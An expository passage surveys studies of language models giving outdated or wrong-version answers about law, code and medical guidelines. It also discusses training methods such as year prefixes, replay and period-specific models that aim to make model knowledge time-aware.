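Specifying the required version in a programming task, like giving an as-of date in a question, does not reliably solve the problem. On a benchmark of 116 Python problems that each specified a version, GPT-4o solved 39.9% within ten attempts, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that on a later benchmark, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), leading models of the time had success rates of 48% to 51%. Some of these failures are probably ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to versions.

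Models may also combine parts of several versions, so an answer that is current on one point may be outdated on another. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that models often mix constructs from different versions of one library in the same program. A legal answer could similarly give the current form for an objection but a deadline from an earlier version of the law.

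Legal text in a prompt may affect the answer the way code does. If so, a tenant who pastes in a landlord's template letter from 2016 may be more likely to get the 2016 rule, even when asking about today's. None of these studies tested legal documents, so this remains a prediction.

### What a date in the prompt can and cannot repair

Adding a date to a prompt can lead a model to give a current fact it has learned, provided that the model associates the fact with that period. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, a date prefix changed the preferred name in only 2% to 7% of the comparison records that had no conflict. This small effect is useful because a developer can't easily restrict dates to the questions that need them. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise conflicts from a model's activations, and it did little better than guessing.

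Naming a year in a question cannot give a model a fact it never learned. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions that named a year in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, and many of the questions were about changes after the models' cutoffs. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. The correct answer was Luis Enrique, who took the job in 2023, after the model's September 2022 cutoff. But the club had replaced Tuchel well before that cutoff, so his name was already out of date when the training text ended. A model that lacks the current fact may therefore give an answer that is older than the latest one in its training text.

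Including a date in the question can also fail to produce the right answer when the change happened before the model's training cutoff. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 answered Toshiba, although Sharp had already taken over. The model may have learned about the sale too weakly to recall it when given the date, or it may not have learned about it at all.

The model's confidence does not help identify such errors. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether several existing methods, including measures of how widely a model's answers vary, could identify facts that had changed since training. The methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that the researchers trained on the models' activations scored 0.83 to 0.95, but it covered only four kinds of fact, such as who coaches a team or owns a company, and ordinary chatbot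 users have no access to the activations.

Experiments may overstate how much putting a date in the prompt helps in practice, because the researchers know when each fact changed. Hossain and colleagues always chose a date within the newer person's term. A user normally gives today's date, which is often later than anything in the training text. The model may have seen that date mainly in predictions and plans, some of which will have turned out wrong.

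Adding a date to a question could backfire, as the EU AI Act shows. Text written before the July 2026 amendment that mentioned high-risk AI systems and autumn 2026 would mostly have described the duties for those systems as already in force by then. A model trained only on such text may be more likely to give the superseded start date if the question includes "as of October 2026".

In a legal question, the useful date to give is often the date of the events. A tenant who objected by email in November 2024 should give that date, because today's date would point to the later version of section 574b. Tests on legal cases are needed to show how much such hints help. A user could ask twice, once with a date before the suspected change and once with a date after it. If the answers differ, the model may have learned both versions, although the later answer could still be a guess. If they are the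 same, either the law did not change on that point or the model cannot produce the other version from a date alone.

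## What tests on amended statutes and guidelines show

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) profiled the legal hallucinations of language models. Later, narrower tests measure whether a model applies the version of a rule that governs the events. The results depend heavily on when the rule changed. A model usually applies the superseded rule if the amendment took effect after its training text ended. When a major reform came years before the cutoff, models often apply the new rule even to events that the old one still governs.

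### German amendments after the cutoff

Prior and colleagues built their benchmark from dated versions of six German statutes on civil law, criminal procedure, and tax, building and commercial law. Software picked sections at random. A language model then looked for successive versions that differed in substance and wrote a case whose outcome depended on the difference. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer reviewed 697 of the resulting questions and kept 312. They rejected a question if the change to the statute was only editorial, both versions led to the same result, or the sample answer contained a legal error.

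Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, such as the one to section 574b. The other 197 describe events that an older version of the law governs. The answer depends on one provision in 113 of those 197 questions and on several in the other 84.

The models answered in four settings. One was closed-book, and another let them search the web. In the other two, software extracted the date of the events from the question and discarded every version of the law that was not in force on that date. The software then gave the model provisions from the remaining versions. In one setting it selected them by similarity to the question, and in the other the model chose them from the statute's table of contents.

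A separate language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version of the law it applied. A legal expert independently scored 192 answers, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.85. The expert and the model agreed least on the cited provisions.

Only ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the post-cutoff questions, because the other three models had later or unknown cutoffs. Closed-book, their average scores for reasoning and for applying the right version were between 0.08 and 0.21. With web search, the averages on the four measures ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, and with date-filtered retrieval from 0.78 to 0.88. The share of answers with full marks is a stricter measure:

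| Model | Setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version applied | Refusals (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Closed-book | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Date filter, similarity | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Date filter, table of contents | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Closed-book | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
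| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Date filter, similarity | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Date filter, table of contents | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |

ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 40% of its answers, but this figure overstates how well it applied the current rules. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful, so guessing would get about half of those right. The model reached the right outcome 46 times but got full marks for using the current version of the rule only 16 times. In at least 30 answers, then, the conclusion was right although the model had not clearly applied the current rule, and a user who checked only the conclusion would not notice.

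The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Prior and colleagues instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. The closed-book setting provided no legal texts, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have refused every question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Excluding refusals raises Claude's share of correct outcomes from 24% to 30%, which is still poor. Neither a refusal nor a confident statement of the old rule counts as a correct answer, but the refusal is much less harmful to a tenant.

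These questions measure staleness because Prior and colleagues chose amendments that the models should not have seen. The low scores therefore don't show whether older text outweighs newer text in a corpus. However, the gazette published the change to section 574b three days before the benchmark's cutoff date, so a few of the correct answers may come from text that the models had seen.

Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 much more than ChatGPT-5.1. Both models could skip the search and answer from their weights, which may explain part of the difference. The date filter gave much more consistent results, and how the provisions were chosen after filtering made no significant difference. The models usually reached the right result when they had the right text, but even with the date filter, only about half of the answers got full marks for legal reasoning.

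### German cases under an older version

The remaining questions reverse the problem by asking about past events to which the older law applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The police may now do this for certain traffic offences, but they could not in March 2017 because the exception took effect that August. In another, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law would answer that the company can recover the whole loss.

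ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered these questions. On the single-provision cases, ChatGPT's closed-book answers got full marks for the version of the provision 35% of the time, Claude's 15% and DeepSeek's 12%. Claude refused 25 of the 113 questions, DeepSeek refused 19 and ChatGPT refused one. Average scores for the outcome were between 0.37 and 0.54 on cases with one provision, and between 0.28 and 0.47 on cases with several.

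Prior and colleagues designed the questions to detect a preference for newer law, but a low version score does not establish one, because it does not show which wrong version a model applied, or whether it clearly applied any version. The researchers also compared cases from before and after 30 October 2014. Scores were slightly higher for the more recent cases, but the difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. The researchers suggest that search engines tend to return the current statute even when a question is about an older one, and they describe their evidence for a bias within the models as mixed.

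Across all 197 questions, ChatGPT-5.2 got six fewer outcomes right with web search than without it. With date-filtered retrieval, it got 73% of the single-provision outcomes right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got about 80%. DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 44% to 50%. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for a subset of the questions.

The test favoured the filter because each question contained a date that software could find with a simple text pattern. A real client may mention no date, or may mention the dates of the contract, the breach and a letter, in which case the software would have to identify which one matters.

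### Chinese judgments and the bias towards newer law

A Chinese benchmark shows much more clearly which version of a law models use when they get the answer wrong. At the start of 2021, China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and other matters. The earlier statutes still govern many disputes that began before then, such as one about a guarantee given in 2016. The Code applies to some of these older disputes, for instance where it fills a gap in the earlier law or better protects the parties' rights.

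Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the Code in half of them and the earlier statutes in the other half. The researchers gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, left out the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions apply. They used the court's citations as the correct answers.

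The score for a case is the number of provisions the model named in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court named. If the court cited two provisions of the old Contract Law and the model named both but gave one in its Civil Code version, the score is 1/2. An additional irrelevant provision would lower it to 1/3. Because naming the wrong provisions also lowers the score, a score of 0.2 does not mean that the model chose the right version in a fifth of the cases.

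Each model answered four random samples of 100 cases from each half. The last column gives the scores when the researchers reminded the model to consider the timing of events and whether laws apply retroactively:

| Model | New Code governs | Older law governs | Older law governs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
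| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Huang and colleagues found that all nine models scored at least 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors came from applying the Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% came from applying an earlier statute where the Code governed.

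This result limits the claim that language models repeat outdated law. The Code took effect years before the models' training text ended, and the models rarely gave the superseded statute when the Code governed a case. A long-standing rule eventually loses its advantage, especially if the reform that replaces it is as large and as widely discussed as a new civil code. A preference for the Code does no harm when someone asks about a dispute that arose this year, but it misleads people whose disputes arose before the Code took effect. Because the researchers balanced the two halves of the benchmark, the scores do not measure how often people would be misled in practice.

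#### Do the models know the older law?

Huang and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests to check whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. In one, they showed a model the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute. The 50 questions covered substantial changes. For example, the Code lets the children of a sibling who died earlier inherit in that sibling's place, whereas the old Succession Law gave this right only to the descendants of a child who died earlier. The models got 88% to 100% right. In the other, they asked 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition, such as a contract formed before 2021 but performed afterwards. All the models got more than 80% right.

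The results suggest that missing knowledge is not the main problem, and the models' answers on old-law cases resemble their answers on dispreferred facts. But the first test measured recognition, which is easier than recall. Each question gave the model the text and offered two options, so guessing would score 50%. A model could pass this test and still be unable to produce the old provision from the facts of a case.

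The reminder is better evidence, because it contained no rule for choosing a version and no information about the case. It still raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.14 to 0.47. A longer hint summarising the rules on retroactivity raised Qwen3-80B's score from 0.39 to 0.51. The models must have had at least some of the knowledge they needed. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less and reached only 0.16 with the longer hint.

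Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases, so their results don't show whether a reminder helps a model tell the two kinds of case apart or simply makes it cite older law more often. If it did the latter, scores on new-law cases would fall, and a lawyer who added the reminder to every question would get fewer wrong answers on old-law cases but more on new-law cases.

#### More reasoning

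Longer reasoning did not consistently help models notice that a guarantee from 2016 predates the Code. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 at high effort, but across all effort levels Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.13 and 0.15. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 0.29, while the version that reasons first scored 0.02. Across 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting, old-law scores hardly correlated with results on two well-known tests of scientific and academic reasoning (0.15 and 0.16). With the reminder, these correlations rose to 0.47 and 0.55. Reasoning ability seems to help mainly once something has directed the model to consider timing.

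Newer models do better but still score lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 on old-law cases and 0.68 on new-law cases at medium effort, and 0.33 and 0.74 at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on old-law cases, depending on effort. Part of the improvement may come from a shift in which version of the law the models apply by default. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its old-law score rose by 0.29, but its new-law score fell by 0.11. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model did get better overall at choosing between the versions.

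### Two explanations for the newer-law bias

Huang and colleagues document the bias but do not establish its cause. One possibility is that the Code dominates the legal text in the training data, which is plausible but not obvious. Suppose an earlier statute stood for 20 years and the corpus ends four years after the Code took effect. The Code would have about 17% of the mentions if the rate of publication were constant, and a little over half if it grew 20% a year. Frequency could then explain a strong preference for the Code only if there had been a burst of additional writing about it. A new civil code probably did cause one, since every textbook, course and commentary on civil law had to change, but the researchers did not count mentions in any corpus.

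Alternatively, the models may default to current law unless a question clearly calls for something else. Most people who ask an assistant about the law want the current rule, so post-training could easily instill this default. It would correct many outdated answers but cause errors in cases whose facts predate the current rule.

The results for Qwen3-30B favour the second explanation. If its two versions share the same pretraining, as their names suggest, the difference between their scores of 0.29 and 0.02 must come from later training rather than from how often the Code appears in the corpus. The GPT-5.4 results also support this explanation, because the model's score changed more than tenfold with the amount of reasoning while its training data stayed the same.

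The effect of the reminder fits both explanations. It could weaken a model's assumption about the date. But a prompt that mentions retroactivity also resembles legal writing about the transition to the Code, where the old statutes appear far more often than in ordinary legal text. A model that only followed frequencies would therefore also shift towards the old law. In four models, Huang and colleagues measured how evenly probability was spread over possible next tokens where the model's reasoning mentioned a version of the law. The hints made the spread more even, as expected if they weakened the models' tendency to apply the Code, whatever had caused that tendency.

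A test on small amendments could separate the two explanations. If frequency drives the bias, the bias should disappear or reverse for amendments that few people wrote about. If the models default to current law, they should tend to give the new version of any rule they have learned in both versions, however little attention the change received. The German questions about older law involve small, scattered amendments, but Prior and colleagues did not record which wrong version the models applied, though someone could probably extract this from the answers.

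### Recalling dates and versions

Choosing the right version is difficult for a model that does not know when each one applied. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested this knowledge directly. Three of the nine tasks in their Chinese benchmark concern the history of statutes. One asks when a particular version took effect, another asks which version was in force on a given day, and a third asks whether a named version was in force on a given day. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the model answered directly and then when it reasoned beforehand:

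| Model | Effective date | Version in force | In force or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 / 81 | 60 / 59 | 67 / 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 / 86 | 60 / 61 | 64 / 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84 / 85 | 46 / 58 | 61 / 91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 / 59 | 40 / 37 | 49 / 79 |
| LegalOne-8B | 44 / 74 | 25 / 47 | 55 / 87 |

Reasoning greatly improved answers to the yes-or-no question, plausibly because a model that recalls the dates of successive versions can compare them with the date in question. It did little to help the two strongest models name the version in force. That task requires an exact label, such as "2009 Amendment", which reasoning can't supply if the model hasn't learned it.

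On average, 85% of the wrong answers to this task named the right statute with the wrong version label. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it left the label out in about 60% of these errors. Li and colleagues interpret this as caution. But they had instructed the models to omit the label if the original version was in force, so an answer without a label, taken literally, names the oldest version of the law. The figures don't distinguish between GPT-5.4 choosing the original version and making a formatting error.

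None of the nine tasks separates amendments made before a model's training cutoff from later ones. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the training data lacked the new fact, that older text outweighed it, or that the question asked for a label few people write out. The questions contain enough dates to sort the amendments into these two groups for each model. Asking about the same amendment with and without a date, as Hossain and colleagues did for office-holders, would also help, since a correct answer to the dated question would show that the model had learned the new version.

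Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite articles of Chinese criminal and procedural law as they stood at a given time. Law students selected provisions whose wording had changed considerably, from 13 amendment versions between 2000 and 2025, and the researchers measured how closely the models' wording matched. All the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on both earlier and later ones.

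Because accuracy drops for earlier versions, weak recall could still explain part of the models' difficulty with old-law cases in the Civil Code results. Models may recognise an old provision when they see it, as in the test by Huang and colleagues, but reproduce its text less accurately than the text of a newer one. Fan and colleagues take 2021 and 2022 to be near the models' training cutoffs. The peak could also mark an effective cutoff earlier than the stated one, as Cheng and colleagues found for Wikipedia. If so, the training text included some of the later versions on which the models did worse, but too rarely for the models to learn their wording.

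### Reading that a court has overruled a precedent

In common-law countries, a court can change the law without any amendment by overruling an earlier decision. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of cases in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled the earlier decision. They gave five models the full text of the later decision and asked which case it overruled. Because the answer was in the prompt, the test measured reading rather than recall.

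Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case correctly in 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 in 71%. The other three models scored between 1% and 33%. Common errors were naming only one of several overruled cases and picking a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. The median opinion was almost 18,000 words long, so the relevant passage was not easy to find.

Naming both cases and asking whether the later one had overruled the earlier one did not make the task reliably easier. GPT-5 correctly answered "true" for 178 of the 236 pairs and wrongly answered "false" for 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. Both models were right every time when the question was reversed to ask whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. But the correct answer was always "true" for the original questions and always "false" for the reversed ones, so a model that tends to say "false" would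 do well on the reversed questions without understanding anything about the cases.

GPT-5 was much better with recent decisions. It found the overruled cases in 82% of the pairs from 1954 onwards, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell only from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to training text that is mostly modern legal writing. This is plausible, but older opinions also use different citation formats and archaic terms, which would make them harder for human readers too. The oldest group contains only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% is six correct answers.

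The test is mainly relevant to remedies that put legal text in the prompt, because a model given the decision that overruled a precedent can still deny that the precedent was overruled. The test provides little evidence about why a model repeats superseded law from memory.

### Revised medical guidelines

Medical guidelines provide the closest thing to a test of changes made before the cutoff, because publishers issue dated editions and researchers can compare their recommendations.

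*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) tests models with 363 multiple-choice questions on the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 editions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose knowledge cutoffs came before the newer edition, did significantly worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored above 90%.

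The study concludes that the improvement comes from what a model's training text covers, not just from the model's size. The comparison can't fully support this, because the models with later cutoffs are also newer and better at most things. Questions about recommendations that stayed the same in both editions would have been a useful control. If the older models had done well on those and badly only on the changed ones, the cutoff would be a much more convincing explanation.

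Still, the newer models chose the 2023 recommendation nine times out of ten, even though they had probably seen a great deal of text based on the 2021 edition. As with the Civil Code, a newer version can prevail over the older one when many people have written about the change. Few medical subjects have received as much attention as the treatment of COVID-19, so the result may not carry over to ordinary guidelines.

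In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same subject from more than 20,000 articles. They then wrote 721 questions about the differences between versions. Each question named the guideline and its year. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations from neither version, and "I don't know".

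GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time and the two invented ones a combined 3% of the time, so it was about ten times as likely to choose the outdated recommendation as either invented one. For OLMo 3 7B, the shares were 58%, 23% and 15%, so the outdated recommendation was about three times as likely as either invented one. This is better evidence of outdated knowledge than the error rates in "Facts Fade Fast", where a cautious answer could look like an outdated one. If the models had been guessing when they didn't know the current recommendation, they would have spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options.

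The comparison is imperfect because a language model wrote the invented options, which may have been easier to reject than something a medical society once recommended. How often a model abstains also affects such figures. GPT-4o chose the outdated recommendation only 8% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions and got 45% right.

#### A gradual decline before the cutoff

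Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually, roughly along a straight line, the more recent the current guideline was, and that the decline began well before the models' cutoffs. If staleness alone caused the errors, accuracy should have been level for all guidelines from before the cutoff and then dropped abruptly. The researchers suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training text than established ones, which people have cited for years.

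The frequency explanation predicts this result for changes that are in the corpus but are too recent to have been mentioned often. The result is consistent with the sharp improvement in the COVID-19 study, because that study compared different models on one change, whereas Guan and colleagues compared many changes within each model. A training cutoff can rule out knowledge of later guidelines, but it doesn't guarantee that a model knows the guidelines issued the year before.

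But Guan and colleagues did not count how often each guideline appears in a corpus, and recent guidelines may differ in other ways, such as making finer distinctions or covering newer drugs with less familiar names. OLMo 3's training data is public, so a direct count may be possible, but it would need to separate mentions of the current recommendation from mentions of the old one.

#### Asking about an older guideline

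Guan and colleagues also asked the same questions with the year of the older guideline, which made the outdated option correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model, so the models often failed to give the older recommendation even when the question stated its year. The bias toward newer law therefore has a counterpart in medicine, where it appears across many separate revisions and not just one famous reform. This gives some support to the view that models favour current information by default, although older recommendations might also be hard to recall.

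Connecting GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to medical search tools changed their accuracy by −3 to +14 percentage points. The largest gain was for GPT-5 on older guidelines, where it still got only 52% right.

In a final experiment, the researchers took guidelines with exactly two versions and tested whether models would endorse each recommendation as of every year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did this in 4% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 2%, while those of the three smaller models never did. Most of GPT-5's answers changed back and forth between neighbouring years without a clear pattern. The classification was strict, since a few stray answers among more than 50 could make a case count as inconsistent. Still, the results suggest that asking a model about two dates is an unreliable way to detect a change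 in the law. Different answers may reflect only the model's uncertainty, and GPT-5 gave them for many pairs of years between which the guideline had not changed.

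## What changes to training can correct

If a model's answers about a guideline switch back and forth from one year to the next, it has not learned when each version applied. One likely reason is that most pretraining text reaches the model without a date. Developers can add dates, change the balance of old and new text, keep training the model as new text appears, or train it on individual corrections. All of these require that someone has already written about the new rule, and some make the model worse at answering questions about older law that still governs past events.

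### A year in front of every passage

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, added the year of publication to the start of each training example, as in "year: 2014". The model then learns the probability of an answer given both the question and the year, instead of fitting one set of probabilities to passages from different years.

In the imaginary injury-reporting example, eighty passages were written before the amendment and twenty after it. If six of the later passages still copy the old figure, only 14 of the 100 passages give the current threshold, "seven". Without dates, a model that matches frequencies therefore gives "seven" a probability of 14%. If each passage starts with its year, the model can learn separate probabilities for the later passages, and "seven" gets 70% when the prefix is a later year. A year prefix therefore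 helps when the corpus contains the current rule but older text outweighs it. It should also help with dispreferred facts, because a developer can put the same prefix in front of every question.

Dhingra and colleagues tested the idea on T5, a Google model that fills gaps in a text. They trained one version on news articles from 2010 to 2018 without dates and another on the same articles with the year prefix. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year. The test questions were about facts that change, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, and about names and dates missing from news sentences. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

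| Training | Total weights | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 0.7 billion | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| One model per year | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Year prefix | 0.7 billion | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The date prefix improved recall of changing facts by only 1.5 points within the training period, even though the model without dates did not receive the year in the test. That model had no information about which period a question concerned, and it often gave the most prominent name from the whole period. For the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, it answered Janet Yellen, while the model with the prefix correctly answered Jerome Powell.

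The gain depended on model size. A version with 110 million weights gained nothing on changing facts, and one with 11 billion gained about two points. A model that keeps facts from different years separate has more to memorise, which may be why this model's lead on news shrank slightly when the researchers extended the training period back to 2004.

No model could name the new office-holder or club when the change came after 2018. The model with the prefix scored higher for 2019 and 2020 because it was better at carrying forward facts that had stayed the same. The prefix can't supply a missing fact, though it may make the model less confident in the old one. When Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the question from 2019 towards 2029, the model with the prefix lost confidence faster in answers that had changed before than in answers that had not. On 86 handwritten questions about the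 future, its uncertainty rose most for things that change often, such as the host city of an annual basketball game. Its confidence about landmarks stayed roughly level until 2022, then fell too.

#### Which date to attach

Labelling training text with its publication date works better for news than for law. A newspaper mostly describes the week it appears, but a judgment can apply rules that parliament replaced years before. Chinese courts were still applying the pre-2021 statutes in judgments from 2022 to 2024, so labelling those judgments by year would teach a model to associate the statutes with the wrong years. Ideally, a label for legal text would state when the rule applied, but someone would have to work that out for each passage.

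Even the date of publication is often missing. If a developer uses the date of the crawl instead, a blog post from 2016 may get the label 2025. With enough such posts about a superseded rule, the model would learn that rule as the law of 2025, and adding the current year to a question would make the error more likely. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns of the opposite mistake, in which software dates a digitised printed work too early and later knowledge enters a model whose training data should end at an earlier year.

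That work trains a series of assistants with different knowledge cutoffs, so a user could in principle choose the one that matches the date of the events. The example answers used in post-training also have to reflect only knowledge from before the cutoff. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to sort the examples by whether they reflected knowledge from before or after 2000, and they acknowledge that it may have misjudged some.

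#### Chronological order

A developer with dated text can also train on it in order, from oldest to newest. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares this with the usual shuffled order. The order changes how useful the year is at each point in training, even though the overall objective, the average loss over a fixed set of documents, stays the same. If a stretch of training text contains only documents from 2015, the year is the same throughout and does little to help a model predict which version of a fact comes next. In shuffled text, the year separates the versions, so a model can lower its loss by using it.

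Chronological training therefore partly defeats the purpose of a year prefix, but it makes a model easier to update later. In models with 110 million weights, it reduced the number of further training steps needed to overwrite an old fact or add a new one by 20% to 52%, depending on the variant and the test of success. In the basic comparison, overwriting a fact took 53 steps instead of 89. A developer who expects to update a model often might accept weaker knowledge of dates in return, although these results may not hold for large models.

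### Choosing and weighting the text

If the corpus has no reliable dates, a developer can still repeat recent text more often. In the threshold example, six of the twenty later passages still give the old figure, so each later passage would have to appear ten times for the current figure to appear as often as the old one. If a rule had been in force for 15 years and changed six months before the cutoff, with a constant rate of publication, each later passage would have to appear thirty times, even if all of them stated the new version. Newly worded passages would probably work better than identical copies.

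The right factor differs from rule to rule, but a developer who weights all recent text has to choose a single one. Text stating the old rule can still outweigh text on a recent amendment if the factor is too small, and older law gets little weight if it is large. Weighting also doesn't help the model tell the periods apart. It only changes which version the model gives by default, so a tenant who objected by email in November 2024 could get the rule from 2025. The models that applied China's Civil Code to disputes from before 2021 already made this kind of error, and more weight on recent text could make it worse. Dhingra and colleagues sampled every year equally for this reason, and note that the best mix depends on how much old facts matter compared with recent ones.

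Removing near-copies requires similar care because it can delete amended pages. TiC-LM, a collection of monthly web crawls, removes near-copies only within each month, partly to keep such updated pages. As a result, an unchanged outdated page stays in every crawl that includes it.

Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected text, which is an obvious place to include current statutes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* finds that the current year implied by the verb tenses of two OLMo 2 models shifted between their two pretraining stages, in line with the text used in each. A late stage can therefore change which year a model treats as current, but it might not update the model's knowledge of section 574b.

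### Continued training on new text

Training on newer text is the only way to update a model's knowledge of a law amended after its cutoff. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and continuing to train the existing model can make it lose earlier knowledge. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly Common Crawl dumps from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on the oldest dump, then on each later one in turn.

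A model updated only on new text gradually got worse at predicting older pages. To prevent this, the researchers tried replay, which mixes text from earlier months into each update. In one version, every month seen so far got an equal share, so by the 114th month new text made up less than 1% of the update. In another, the newest month always got half. This second version, combined with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights over the years, did about as well on general web text as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, and it used 2.6 times less computation.

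Replay did not help on every subject. The table shows how much higher or lower a model's perplexity was than that of a model trained on all months together, for test text from about the time the model had reached:

| Test text | New text only | Half new, half replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about mathematics | +3.0% | −0.8% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +3.9% |
| Stack Overflow, a programming forum | +4.6% | +6.7% |
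| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +3.3% |

Replaying old text during training helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a library from the 1990s, but hurt where the subject had changed quickly. Li and colleagues attribute the PyTorch result to replayed pages that were collected before the library existed. A statute book contains both stable and changing material. Replay should protect knowledge of the many sections that stay the same and of older versions that still govern past events, but it also adds more superseded statements about the few sections that changed.

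Marking training text with its year makes this conflict less severe. When Dhingra and colleagues updated their models with news from 2019, the model without dates learned the new facts but got worse on those from 2010 to 2018. The model with the year prefix lost very little as long as new text made up no more than 60% of the mix. With equal parts old and new text, it needed only 10,000 further steps to perform as well as a model retrained for 300,000. For law, this is the strongest argument for dated training text, because the update adds the new version of a regulation without displacing the old one.

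The TiC-LM tests measured how well models predicted text, not whether they answered questions correctly, because accuracy tests were too noisy at this scale. The results also suggest that frequent updates may not keep a model's knowledge current. Models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia text best only after training on crawls from several years later. One explanation offered in the paper is that Wikipedia pages reach Common Crawl with a delay. Training on last month's crawl may therefore teach a model very little about last month's amendments.

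### Separate components for separate periods

A developer can train separate models on text from different periods instead of training one model on every version of a fact. For *TiMoE* (2025), Faro, Fan and colleagues trained six small models, each on two years of web text between 2013 and 2024. For a question about 2018, the software excludes every model trained on later text and averages the probabilities from the rest. The excluded models cannot add later facts to the answer, which is useful when an older law governs a case.

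The averaging seems less suited to a question about today, because it then includes all six models. Suppose that parliament amended a rule at the start of 2023. Five of the six models were trained only on older text, so if each model assigns its version of the rule a probability of 100% and all six count equally, the superseded rule gets a probability of 5/6, or 83%. Faro and colleagues also trained a router, a small network that gives the models different weights depending on the text. On their multiple-choice questions about changing facts, the routed versions scored about 3 points higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters, and they were particularly good at avoiding outdated answers. So the router can correct some of the imbalance, though the benchmark only required choosing from a list of answers and did not include statutes.

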